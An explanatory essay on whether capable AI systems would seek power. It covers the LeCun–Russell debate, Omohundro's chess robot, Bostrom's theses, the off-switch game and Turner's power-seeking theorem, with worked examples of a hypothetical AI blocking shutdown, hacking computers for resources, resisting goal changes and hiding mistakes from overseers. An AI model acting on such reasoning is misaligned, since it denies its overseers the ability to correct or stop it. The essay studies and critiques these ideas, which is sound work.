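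Zador also compared the murderous robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, offers 642 and −638. He said this is a solution, but not a natural or likely one. People do prefer natural solutions, but an optimiser selects whatever scores highest, and 642 and −638 score the same as 2 and 2 unless someone has written a preference for small numbers into the score.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them idiotic objectives without safeguards. (Pinker makes a similar argument about stupidity.) He argued that several things would protect us. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Designers can put safeguards into the objective and add more when something goes wrong. Machines are physically vulnerable,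 and a second machine built only to neutralise the first would beat it. He compared worrying about robots without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes.

The first of these protections works for a robot that makes one cup of coffee, but not for the machine in Olds's question, which would never finish its task of making as much money as possible on the stock market. The plan to add safeguards later depends on the machine letting people add them. A robot whose only objective is to make coffee has the same reason to prevent people from changing that objective as to prevent them from switching it off.

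LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the company had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, which showed that capable people had given a very powerful system a bad objective. He admitted that Facebook had been able to correct the mistake, so the case gives some support to both men.

LeCun's most interesting reply was that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones do. Otherwise, he argued, we could not explain why solitary animals such as orangutans do not dominate one another. But an orangutan that feeds alone would gain little by dominating its neighbours. If control is only a means, animals should pursue it when it helps them and neglect it when it doesn't, so we would expect the orangutan's behaviour whether instrumental goals are weak or strong. Better evidence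 for LeCun's claim would be an intelligent animal or machine that stood to gain a lot from control, could get it easily, and still didn't pursue it.

By the end, everyone had given some ground. Zador accepted that the robot's attack was a solution, and agreed that giving machines the right values was an important and unsolved problem. LeCun proposed points on which he and Russell might agree, including that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He still denied much risk of someone accidentally building a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio thought it reasonable to hope that researchers would solve the problem, but would not call it certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not take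 that risk with human existence. Russell, who conceded the least, also made the largest demand, that researchers stop building machines around fixed objectives, a practice he expected to become less tenable as the machines grew more powerful. The imaginary coffee robot illustrates his worry but cannot show how often real machines would behave that way.

The argument moves from primate instincts to the reliability of safeguards. Pinker notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peak in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. This is good evidence that people make dangerous technology safer when they can study the failures and try again. That method is harder to apply to Russell's robot, because its failures include disabling the person who would study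 them.

LeCun's later research makes the coffee robot more relevant than it was in 2019. He said then that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies for achieving an objective in the real world. In *Learning Abstractions* he describes the system he would like to build. A user would specify a desired state of the world, and the system would use a model of how the world responds to actions to search for a sequence of actions that leads there. Such a system would be much closer to Russell's robot than a chatbot is, and LeCun would have to build in the safeguards he once compared to brakes.

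### Wolves, dogs and chatbots

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputed the fourth and seemingly safest premise, that AI never went through natural selection, in a 2023 paper called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that he relied on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. These conditions don't require genes or living bodies. Developers build many different AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of those that succeed. Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armies would therefore favour selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything.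 He doubted that the conditions under which animals evolve altruism, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would hold between people and much more capable machines.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but call these conditions a bare minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the standard cases, small random changes build up, and individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI developers make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors, and can partly predict what a change will do. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

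They think AI resembles a domestic animal. In a popular version for Human Progress, Boudry points out that most dog breeds are friendly because breeders have long refused to breed from dogs that attack people. He says a species is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domestic, because they mostly choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet this standard, since people decide which models to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges someone to leave a spouse, its makers rush to correct it.

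Boudry supports the comparison with a passage from Darwin that also shows its weakness. Darwin wrote that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. An AI developer who selects for obedience has the same limitation. An obedient model and one that behaves well only when someone is checking get the same scores, so the developer has no reason to prefer the first. The chatbot failures that companies corrected quickly were visible to everyone.

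In a made-up example, one customer-service agent in ten hides its mistakes. Customers never hear about the mistakes and are pleased, so businesses make three new copies of each agent that hides them for every two of each honest one. After ten rounds of copying, about 87 per cent of the agents hide their mistakes, though nobody asked for this and no agent wanted to spread. If developers inspect the agents before each round and delete the dishonest ones they catch, dishonesty becomes rarer when they catch more than a third of them and keeps spreading when they catch fewer. In effect, Hendrycks expects developers to catch too few, or not to want to look, while Boudry and Friederich expect them to catch enough.

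Breeding can also cause problems when it succeeds. As Boudry acknowledges, people have bred some dogs for aggression. Businesses want AI agents that finish the job even when something gets in the way, and developers who select for this are selecting for goal-directed behaviour. Such an agent may have no interest in its own survival, but it may act as though it does if someone tries to switch it off before the job is done.

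Boudry also admits that thousands of years of breeding have not quite removed the wolf's instincts from dogs, and that cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. He wants AI developers to do better than breeders and produce systems without "even a hint of a self-preservation instinct". A machine built from scratch would have no inherited instincts to remove, but language models begin by learning from human writing, and natural selection shaped the people who wrote it. A model could pick up ambitious human habits from that writing without ever having competed for food or mates, so the fourth premise can be literally true and still offer less protection than LeCun and Zador supposed.

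Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that AI systems could become a grave danger if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. They think such systems would resist reprogramming much as people resist being killed. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without human control. The three warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence, as simpler organisms do. Boudry agrees that evolution deserves more attention, but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

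Boudry also finds it strange that so many people prefer the instrumental argument to the evolutionary one. Natural selection has produced selfish creatures many times, he writes, while the instrumental argument depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He is right that selection has often produced selfishness. But Russell's robot needs only a goal, an obstacle to it, and a procedure that finds the best policy, so even developers with perfect control over which systems they copied could breed one that presses the button.

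Observation could help settle the dispute about selection. Researchers could take a fault that developers are trying to remove, such as ignoring limits users have set, and track it through successive generations of models, using tests the models cannot recognise as tests. They could also record how widely businesses adopt each model. Hendrycks's view would gain support if the models with the fault spread faster and the fault became more common despite the developers' efforts. The evidence would favour Boudry and Friederich if developers withdrew profitable models because of the fault and it faded even in the disguised tests. The clearest sign of a feral population would be AI systems that copied themselves onto computers without permission and passed on changes that helped the next copies do the same. A single escaped program would not be enough, because selection needs many copies that differ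 from one another.

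## The chess machine that behaves like a sociopath

Someone who accepts that a machine would have no grievance or interest in rank can still fear it because it lacks a conscience. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this idea its best-known form in March 2008, at a conference in Memphis. Another speaker had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro told them chess machines could be dangerous too. The transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot that resists attempts to unplug it, breaks into other computers to copy itself, steals resources, and generally behaves like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

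In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot has become a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". The piece draws on his journal article *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). A sociopath is a kind of person, so it is understandable that sceptics suspect him of reading human traits into the machine. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls listeners who stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him, and critics who called the argument anthropomorphic.

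### Six wins or none

Omohundro's chess robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, in this case how many games the robot wins. The robot takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Omohundro argues mostly in words, but made-up figures make the reasoning easy to check.

Suppose the robot has ten games left and a 0.6 chance of winning each. If everyone leaves it alone, its expected total is 6 wins. If a technician unplugs it, the total is 0. Blocking the technician would take time and effort equivalent to half a win, leaving an expected total of 5.5. Since 5.5 is more than 0, the robot blocks the technician, and the calculation includes no term for fear.

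The robot also behaves differently from a frightened person. Suppose an identical copy would play the ten games in its place. Letting the technician pull the plug would then lead to 6 wins and preventing it would lead to 5.5, so the robot does nothing. Someone afraid of dying would take little comfort from a twin who could finish the tournament. Omohundro expects copies to protect themselves in most cases, but only because each can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

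The robot doesn't have to be paranoid either. If the technician will pull the plug with probability *p*, doing nothing is worth 6(1 − *p*) and blocking the plug is still worth 5.5, so the robot blocks it only when *p* is greater than one in twelve. The robot may estimate such risks accurately instead of overestimating them as a paranoid person does. It would look paranoid to us only if precautions reduced the payoff so little that a tiny risk justified them.

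If the designers add a value of 7 for letting a technician pull the plug, the robot will obey, because blocking is still worth only 5.5. The robot was dangerous because its designers had left that value out of its goal. Omohundro allows for this, since he calls self-protection a "drive" in the sense of a tendency that a system will act on unless something counteracts it.

The 7 creates a new problem, because a robot that nobody disturbs can expect only 6. Such a robot would do better to provoke the technician into pulling the plug, as long as the provocation itself lowered its total by less than 1. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about this kind of difficulty, which show that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

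The designers could instead make obedience worth exactly as many wins as the robot can still expect, which is 6 at the start and 3 after five games. The robot would then gain nothing by provoking the technician or stopping the shutdown, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken switch.

### More computers and no checkers

Omohundro derives the robot's drive to acquire resources in the same way. Suppose that extra computing power would raise its chance of winning each game from 0.6 to 0.8, and that breaking into someone's computers would reduce its utility by half a win. Over ten games, its expected utility is then 7.5 wins with the break-in and 6 without it. The robot breaks in because its utility function gives no weight to property or the law. Omohundro adds that the robot could also use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

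Punishment can change the robot's choice. If the owner has a one in four chance of catching the robot and switching it off before the first game, the break-in is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.5, or 5.5, and the robot does not break in. Omohundro recommends punishment alongside better goals. He puts sociopaths at 4 per cent of the human population and observes that laws and their enforcement usually keep them from doing harm.

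The third drive protects the goal itself. Suppose the technician wants to reprogram the robot so that half of its ten games are checkers. A robot that also valued checkers would accept the change, but this one counts only chess wins. It expects 3 if it accepts the change and 5.5 if it gives up half a win to prevent it, so it resists. This may be the most troublesome of the drives, because people would normally deal with the others by correcting the goal.

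One of the exceptions Omohundro lists bears on Yudkowsky's story of the AI that someone punches in the nose. A machine in a conflict might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and show the change to its opponents, so that they believe it will retaliate even when doing so sets back its other goals. Yudkowsky thought an AI would do better to treat retaliation as only a means to an end. If Omohundro is right about this exception, a machine could end up with something that works like vindictiveness without having evolved it, because vindictiveness is a good deterrent.

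The calculations above apply only to a machine that can represent being unplugged, can do something about it, and values games it has not yet played. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) likewise concerns systems that can foresee the consequences of their actions. An ordinary chess program compares only moves on the board, so his reasoning gives us no cause to fear it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, overlooks this difference when it objects that his reasoning would make us fear even simple chess algorithms.

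They also assume a machine with consistent preferences. Omohundro expects powerful systems to become consistent, however their makers build them, because inconsistency leaves them worse off. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and a clever opponent could take money from them at every stop. A machine that could redesign itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. But removing them takes effort too, and a machine that never meets a clever opponent may lose little by keeping a few. Omohundro's argument is therefore much stronger on what a consistent maximiser would do than on whether AI systems will become consistent maximisers.

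### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which begins with a warning against anthropomorphism. He argues that an AI could be far less like us than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved and would probably care about things like food and injury, while an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

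The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and he notes that it doesn't imply that building a machine with a chosen goal would be easy.

The second is the instrumental convergence thesis. He claims only that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He names five things an agent has reason to do: stay in existence, keep its final goals, improve its own thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources.

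Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that we feel and might resist through willpower. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because not doing it causes trouble that interferes with nearly everything else. His example is a good answer to the charge that convergence depends on instinct.

A limited goal offers less protection than it seems to. LeCun argued that a robot loses its reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be perfectly certain that it has counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has no better use for its time, it will go on acquiring resources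 for more checks. Designers could prevent this by giving the machine a reason to stop, such as a small penalty for each further action, but only if they foresaw the problem.

The second thesis has limits that its critics could emphasize more. Bostrom concedes that an agent without easy ways to gather resources, or one that faces equally powerful competitors, may find that expanding is not worth the effort. An agent with good advisers may not need to become cleverer. His "wide range" of goals is also vague, and only a later theorem gave it anything like a proportion. A particular machine's behavior would still depend on its goal and its opportunities.

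### What the robot shares with a psychopath

People often use the informal word "sociopath" interchangeably with "psychopath". Psychologists describe psychopathy as a cluster of traits that usually includes a lack of empathy and remorse, shallow emotions, a readiness to manipulate people, superficial charm, self-importance, impulsiveness and a craving for excitement. Many psychopaths also enjoy having power over others.

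The chess robot shares a psychopath's lack of concern for others. Its utility function gives no weight to anyone's welfare, so injuring the technician would matter to it only if the injury led to fewer wins, and it would feel no remorse. It would also manipulate people when that helped it win more games. But unlike human psychopaths, who sometimes lie for amusement or out of habit, it would tell the truth whenever lying gained it nothing.

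The robot lacks the other traits of a sociopath. It can't get bored, so it doesn't look for thrills, and it would play its thousandth dull endgame as carefully as its first. It doesn't give up a larger reward later for a smaller one now, as an impulsive person does, because it counts a win in the tenth game exactly as much as a win in the first. It has no inflated sense of its own importance, since it would let a copy replace it. It might take control of a building to protect its power supply, but if running the building meant losing even one game, it would hand it back more readily than someone who loved power.

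Calling the robot a "sociopath" therefore mostly means that it lacks concern for others. When a person lacks such concern, we look for a cause in their genes or upbringing, because most children develop it. A program's lack of concern needs no such explanation. Programs, including ordinary ones like spreadsheets, start out without concern for people, and designers or training have to supply it.

A lack of concern is not enough to make a machine dangerous, since spreadsheets have no concern for anyone and are harmless. The chess robot is dangerous because it also has a goal that extends into the future and the ability to act on the world. Omohundro's comparison fairly describes what the robot would do, but "sociopath" was a poor choice of word because readers will also imagine cruelty and charm. His argument doesn't depend on the word.

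### Artificially stupid

Pinker thinks such a machine would not deserve to be called intelligent. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he considers a system that makes paperclips and is "oblivious to every other goal", including the goal of not turning people into paperclips. He calls it "artificially stupid" and says that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power.

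"Oblivious" can mean that the machine doesn't know what people want or that it doesn't care. A robot that didn't know would indeed be stupid, and it would also be bad at protecting its plug, which requires foreseeing what the technician will do. A robot that knew but didn't care need not be stupid. A swindler may understand what a lonely widow wants better than her own children do, and that understanding helps him rob her. Better knowledge of the technician's wishes would improve the chess robot's estimate of *p*, but the robot would still give those wishes zero weight.

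Bostrom connects this distinction to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging his life to suit this preference.

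Pinker can reserve the word "intelligent" for machines that balance many goals, but the machine he calls stupid could still outwit the people trying to unplug it. His claim that nobody would build such a machine and give it power is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a definition. Today's language models are some evidence for his view, since they interpret requests far more sensibly than a program that can only count paperclips. But designers still have to make a machine act on what it understands, and they can fail even when it understands very well.

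### Strawberry fields

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it projects "no-holds-barred capitalism" onto the machine, rather than the traits of a primate or a psychopath. He discusses an example from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, in which an AI given the task of picking strawberries destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave like this, or would like to, growing exponentially, crushing their competitors and ignoring the damage.

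This may well be true of Musk, but it is a version of the origin claim. Chiang remarks that the billionaires' fears needn't reflect a real threat, which is right only in the sense that the origin of the fears doesn't show whether the threat is real or imaginary. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that Chiang has noticed one case of something more general. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for winning elections, and any such process can ignore whatever its measure leaves out. Omohundro similarly applies his drives to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria.

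Chiang's evidence helps the case of the people he is criticising. He describes how Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Nobody at Uber had to dislike the drivers to do this. But a company consists of people, some of whom are greedy or ambitious, so the example can't show that a system without human motives would do the same.

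Chiang also wonders why a machine that can solve problems beyond any human can't do what most adults have done, and stop to ask whether its plan is a good idea. He calls this ability insight. The chess robot could stop and ask, but it would judge the plan by the number of games it expected to win, so it would approve the plan. It would reject the plan only if it had some other standard to judge by. Part of Chiang's remedy for companies comes from outside them. He writes that because companies lack insight, we expect governments to regulate them. Omohundro wants a legal structure for machines for much the same reason.

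### A robot that is unsure of its goal

The most constructive reply comes from Russell and his colleagues, who kept the same calculation but changed the robot's goal. Russell's coffee robot had a fully specified goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what a human wants, but which is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a household robot must decide whether to clear out its owner's attic. Clearing it is worth 10 if she wants it done and −6 if she treasures what is up there, and the robot treats the two cases as equally likely. It has three options.

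- It can disable its off switch and clear the attic, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6, or 2.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the job and wait. If she wants the attic cleared, she lets the robot continue, and if she doesn't, she switches it off. This is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5.

The robot waits because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action would help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either. A robot can therefore defer to a human without humility, just as a machine can block its plug without fear.

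The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the owner presses the wrong button with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, so the robot gains by waiting only if *e* is below three in eight. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that she wants the attic cleared, it waits only if she errs less than about 3 per cent of the time. Sometimes we would want a robot not to wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot would deny an adult the switch too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tried several models of imperfect human choice and found that the robot left its switch alone only if it was uncertain.

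Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model, the robot can learn only from the human. If the household robot could learn the owner's wishes from her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide about the attic.

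Philosophers and computer scientists have found other gaps. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain of learning our actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that a robot built to defer can still resist correction if it starts with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality.

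The gap in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) is more surprising because it appears even when the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI's code works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

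If the AI always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes bypasses a user whose interests it fully shares, and on average she benefits. This is not a takeover, but someone who saw only that the AI acted without permission couldn't distinguish it from a machine that didn't care. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

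All these results concern a robot that is already trying to satisfy human preferences. Doubt alone would not make the chess robot safe. It could be very unsure how many games it will win and still have no reason to consult the technician, whose wishes don't count towards its score. Designers would first have to give it a goal that includes those wishes, and the off-switch game doesn't show how to do that. *The Veto Variable* describes one proposal, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that deference becomes a stable habit. A machine trained this way might defer because deference had earned it reward, whether or not it had any doubts.

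## A theorem about power without psychology

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case mostly in words, with chess robots and paperclips as examples, so a sceptic can suspect that human traits slipped in unnoticed. A mathematical proof leaves less room for this because its assumptions must be explicit. The best-known proof in this area is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). The paper opens with the disagreement between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and others, including LeCun, Zador and Pinker, who suspect that this worry comes from anthropomorphism. Turner and colleagues asked what follows if we assume only that an agent is extremely good at pursuing some goal, without assuming which goal.

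### States, rewards and power

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard simplification in reinforcement learning. At any moment the world is in one of a finite number of *states*. The agent chooses an action, and the world moves to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An *optimal policy* collects as much reward over time as possible. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent.

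By power, Turner and colleagues mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with most things, and someone in handcuffs has very little. To measure the power of a state *s*, they ask how well an optimal policy could do from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

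*R*(*s*) is the reward for the state itself, and *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects when it starts there. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't change that. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

### Three rooms and an off switch

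Suppose a cleaning robot has finished its work and is standing next to its off switch. If it switches itself off, it stays off for good. If it stays on, it rolls through a corridor into the kitchen, the library or the greenhouse, and remains there. The robot is therefore off in one possible end state and on in three.

We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. If the robot is very patient, its moment in the corridor hardly matters, and it does best by going to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so switching off is optimal with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. With *n* rooms, staying on is optimal with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine rooms and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

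The corridor also has more power than the off state. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single reward averages 1/2, so the power of being off is 1/2. From the corridor the robot can take the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. (That this equals the probability above is a coincidence of using evenly spread rewards.)

The probability that staying on is optimal depends on how much weight the robot gives to future rewards. When γ is 0, the robot looks only one step ahead and compares the reward for being in the corridor with the reward for being off. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the probability drops to 1/2.

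### The argument from swapping

The result doesn't depend on drawing the numbers at random. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. Being off gets the largest number in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other eighteen, so staying on is optimal in three-quarters of the cases.

The general proof uses a similar idea. If a goal gives being off a higher reward than the kitchen, swapping the two rewards produces a goal that gives the kitchen the higher one. Turner and colleagues extend this to whole sets of options. Suppose the options open to an agent after one action include a copy of the options after another, with different states in the corresponding places. Then, under conditions that stop the two sets of options from interfering with each other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the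 first action as favour the second.

Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further result for agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. For these agents, only the states they can end up in matter. For any given state, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay there forever. This applies both to a spot in the middle of the library and to being switched off. A robot can cross the library on its way somewhere else, but it can't pass through being switched off, so an optimal policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown altogether.

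Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes in a single final state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Suppose we replace the game's scoring with arbitrary rewards for its states. For most ways of assigning those rewards, avoiding immediate death would still be optimal.

Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents don't always seek power, so power is not defined as whatever such agents seek. In one of their environments, going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the more powerful position is a detour. Similarly, a driver heading to the coast has no reason to visit a large motorway junction just because more roads leave from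 it.

### Which goals does training produce?

In the robot example, we gave every order of the four rewards equal weight. Suppose instead that half of all goals rank being off highest when somebody asks the robot to switch off, and the other half are drawn as before. The probability that staying on is optimal is then ½ × 0 + ½ × ¾, or 3/8. Adding rooms raises this probability, but never to half. With ninety-nine rooms, it is 49.5 per cent.

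This is consistent with the theorem, which also covers rearrangements of lopsided distributions like this one. If half of the goals favoured the kitchen instead of being off, staying on would be optimal with probability 7/8, and the same is true for the library and the greenhouse. Three of the four distributions therefore favour staying on, as the theorem requires. But developers who have produced the fourth, which favours switching off, needn't worry about the other three.

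Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their "most" gives equal weight to all rearrangements, although designers usually try to specify a good reward function and so make some goals much more likely than others. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) explains why counting rearrangements of an agent's values can mislead. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would prefer to rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But the added options make him no more likely to commit one, because he did not get his values at random. Thorstad thinks the same could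 be true of a machine that can learn morality and has reasonably good training.

This is a strong objection to reading the 3/4 as a forecast, but it doesn't show how well real machines will be trained. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who consider only the goals that are consistent with an agent's training. They conclude that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, if nobody asked the cleaning robot to switch off during training, the training might rule out goals that leave the floors dirty without settling how highly the robot ranks being off. The counting argument would then regain some of its force. Developers could add shutdown requests to the training, but they would still need to find out whether the robot complied in situations it had not met before.

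### Survival without control

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent with random desires, but reaches a weaker conclusion than Turner and colleagues. On his assumptions, if an agent chooses between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either one. The robot example gave 3/4 instead, and the difference comes from whether the robot can choose its room.

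Suppose a robot that stays on ends up in one of the three rooms at random. Staying on is then worth the average of the three rewards. If we draw all the rewards from a distribution that is symmetric around its mean, this average is equally likely to be above or below the reward for being off, so the probability that staying on is better falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The advantage of staying on therefore comes only from being able to pick the best room afterwards.

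Gallow does find that random desires lead to three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The first arises because an average of several outcomes is rarely extreme, so among many acts, one with a definite result is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

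Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its ends without preserving those ends. Turner and colleagues avoid the issue because the reward function in their model never changes, but for the same reason we can't use their theorem to determine whether a machine would resist reprogramming.

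In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts, including one based on probability, undermine the frightening conclusions. Turner and colleagues can answer that in their model, promoting a goal means collecting more reward. But anyone who applies the model to a real machine still has to explain what corresponds to reward.

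### A choice between travel agents

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), defends part of the idea. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. If one position gives an agent all the options of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, and may even accept some risk to reach it. Staying alive usually puts an agent in such a position, because it can still choose not to act and so get roughly what would have happened without it. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. His surviving agent has control over what happens next, which may be why he finds a reason for survival and Gallow does not.

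Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and for many of these Tarsney proves that nobody can predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals. One of his examples is like a choice between two travel agencies, each of which will send a customer to one of three cities. The first lets her rule out one city and then tosses a coin between the other two. The second lets her name a favourite, then sends her there with probability 3/5 and to each of the others with probability 1/5.

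A customer who hates one city and would be happy with either of the others should go to the first travel agent, where she is certain to be satisfied, because her chance at the second is only 4/5. A customer who would enjoy only one of the cities should go to the second, where her chance of getting it is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Which travel agent gives a customer more power therefore depends on whether she is easy or hard to please.

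Tarsney thinks this difficulty mostly disappears for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal. But if many others can stop future AI systems and seeking power is risky, he expects the theory to be of little use in predicting what those systems will do. He does not claim that real systems will have random goals.

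### From keeping options open to taking over

An agent that seeks power might not seek very much of it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even fewer people would want to rule the world. An argument that machines will take over therefore has to show that they will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues do not prove this, and the cleaning-robot example has nobody else for the robot to take power from. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

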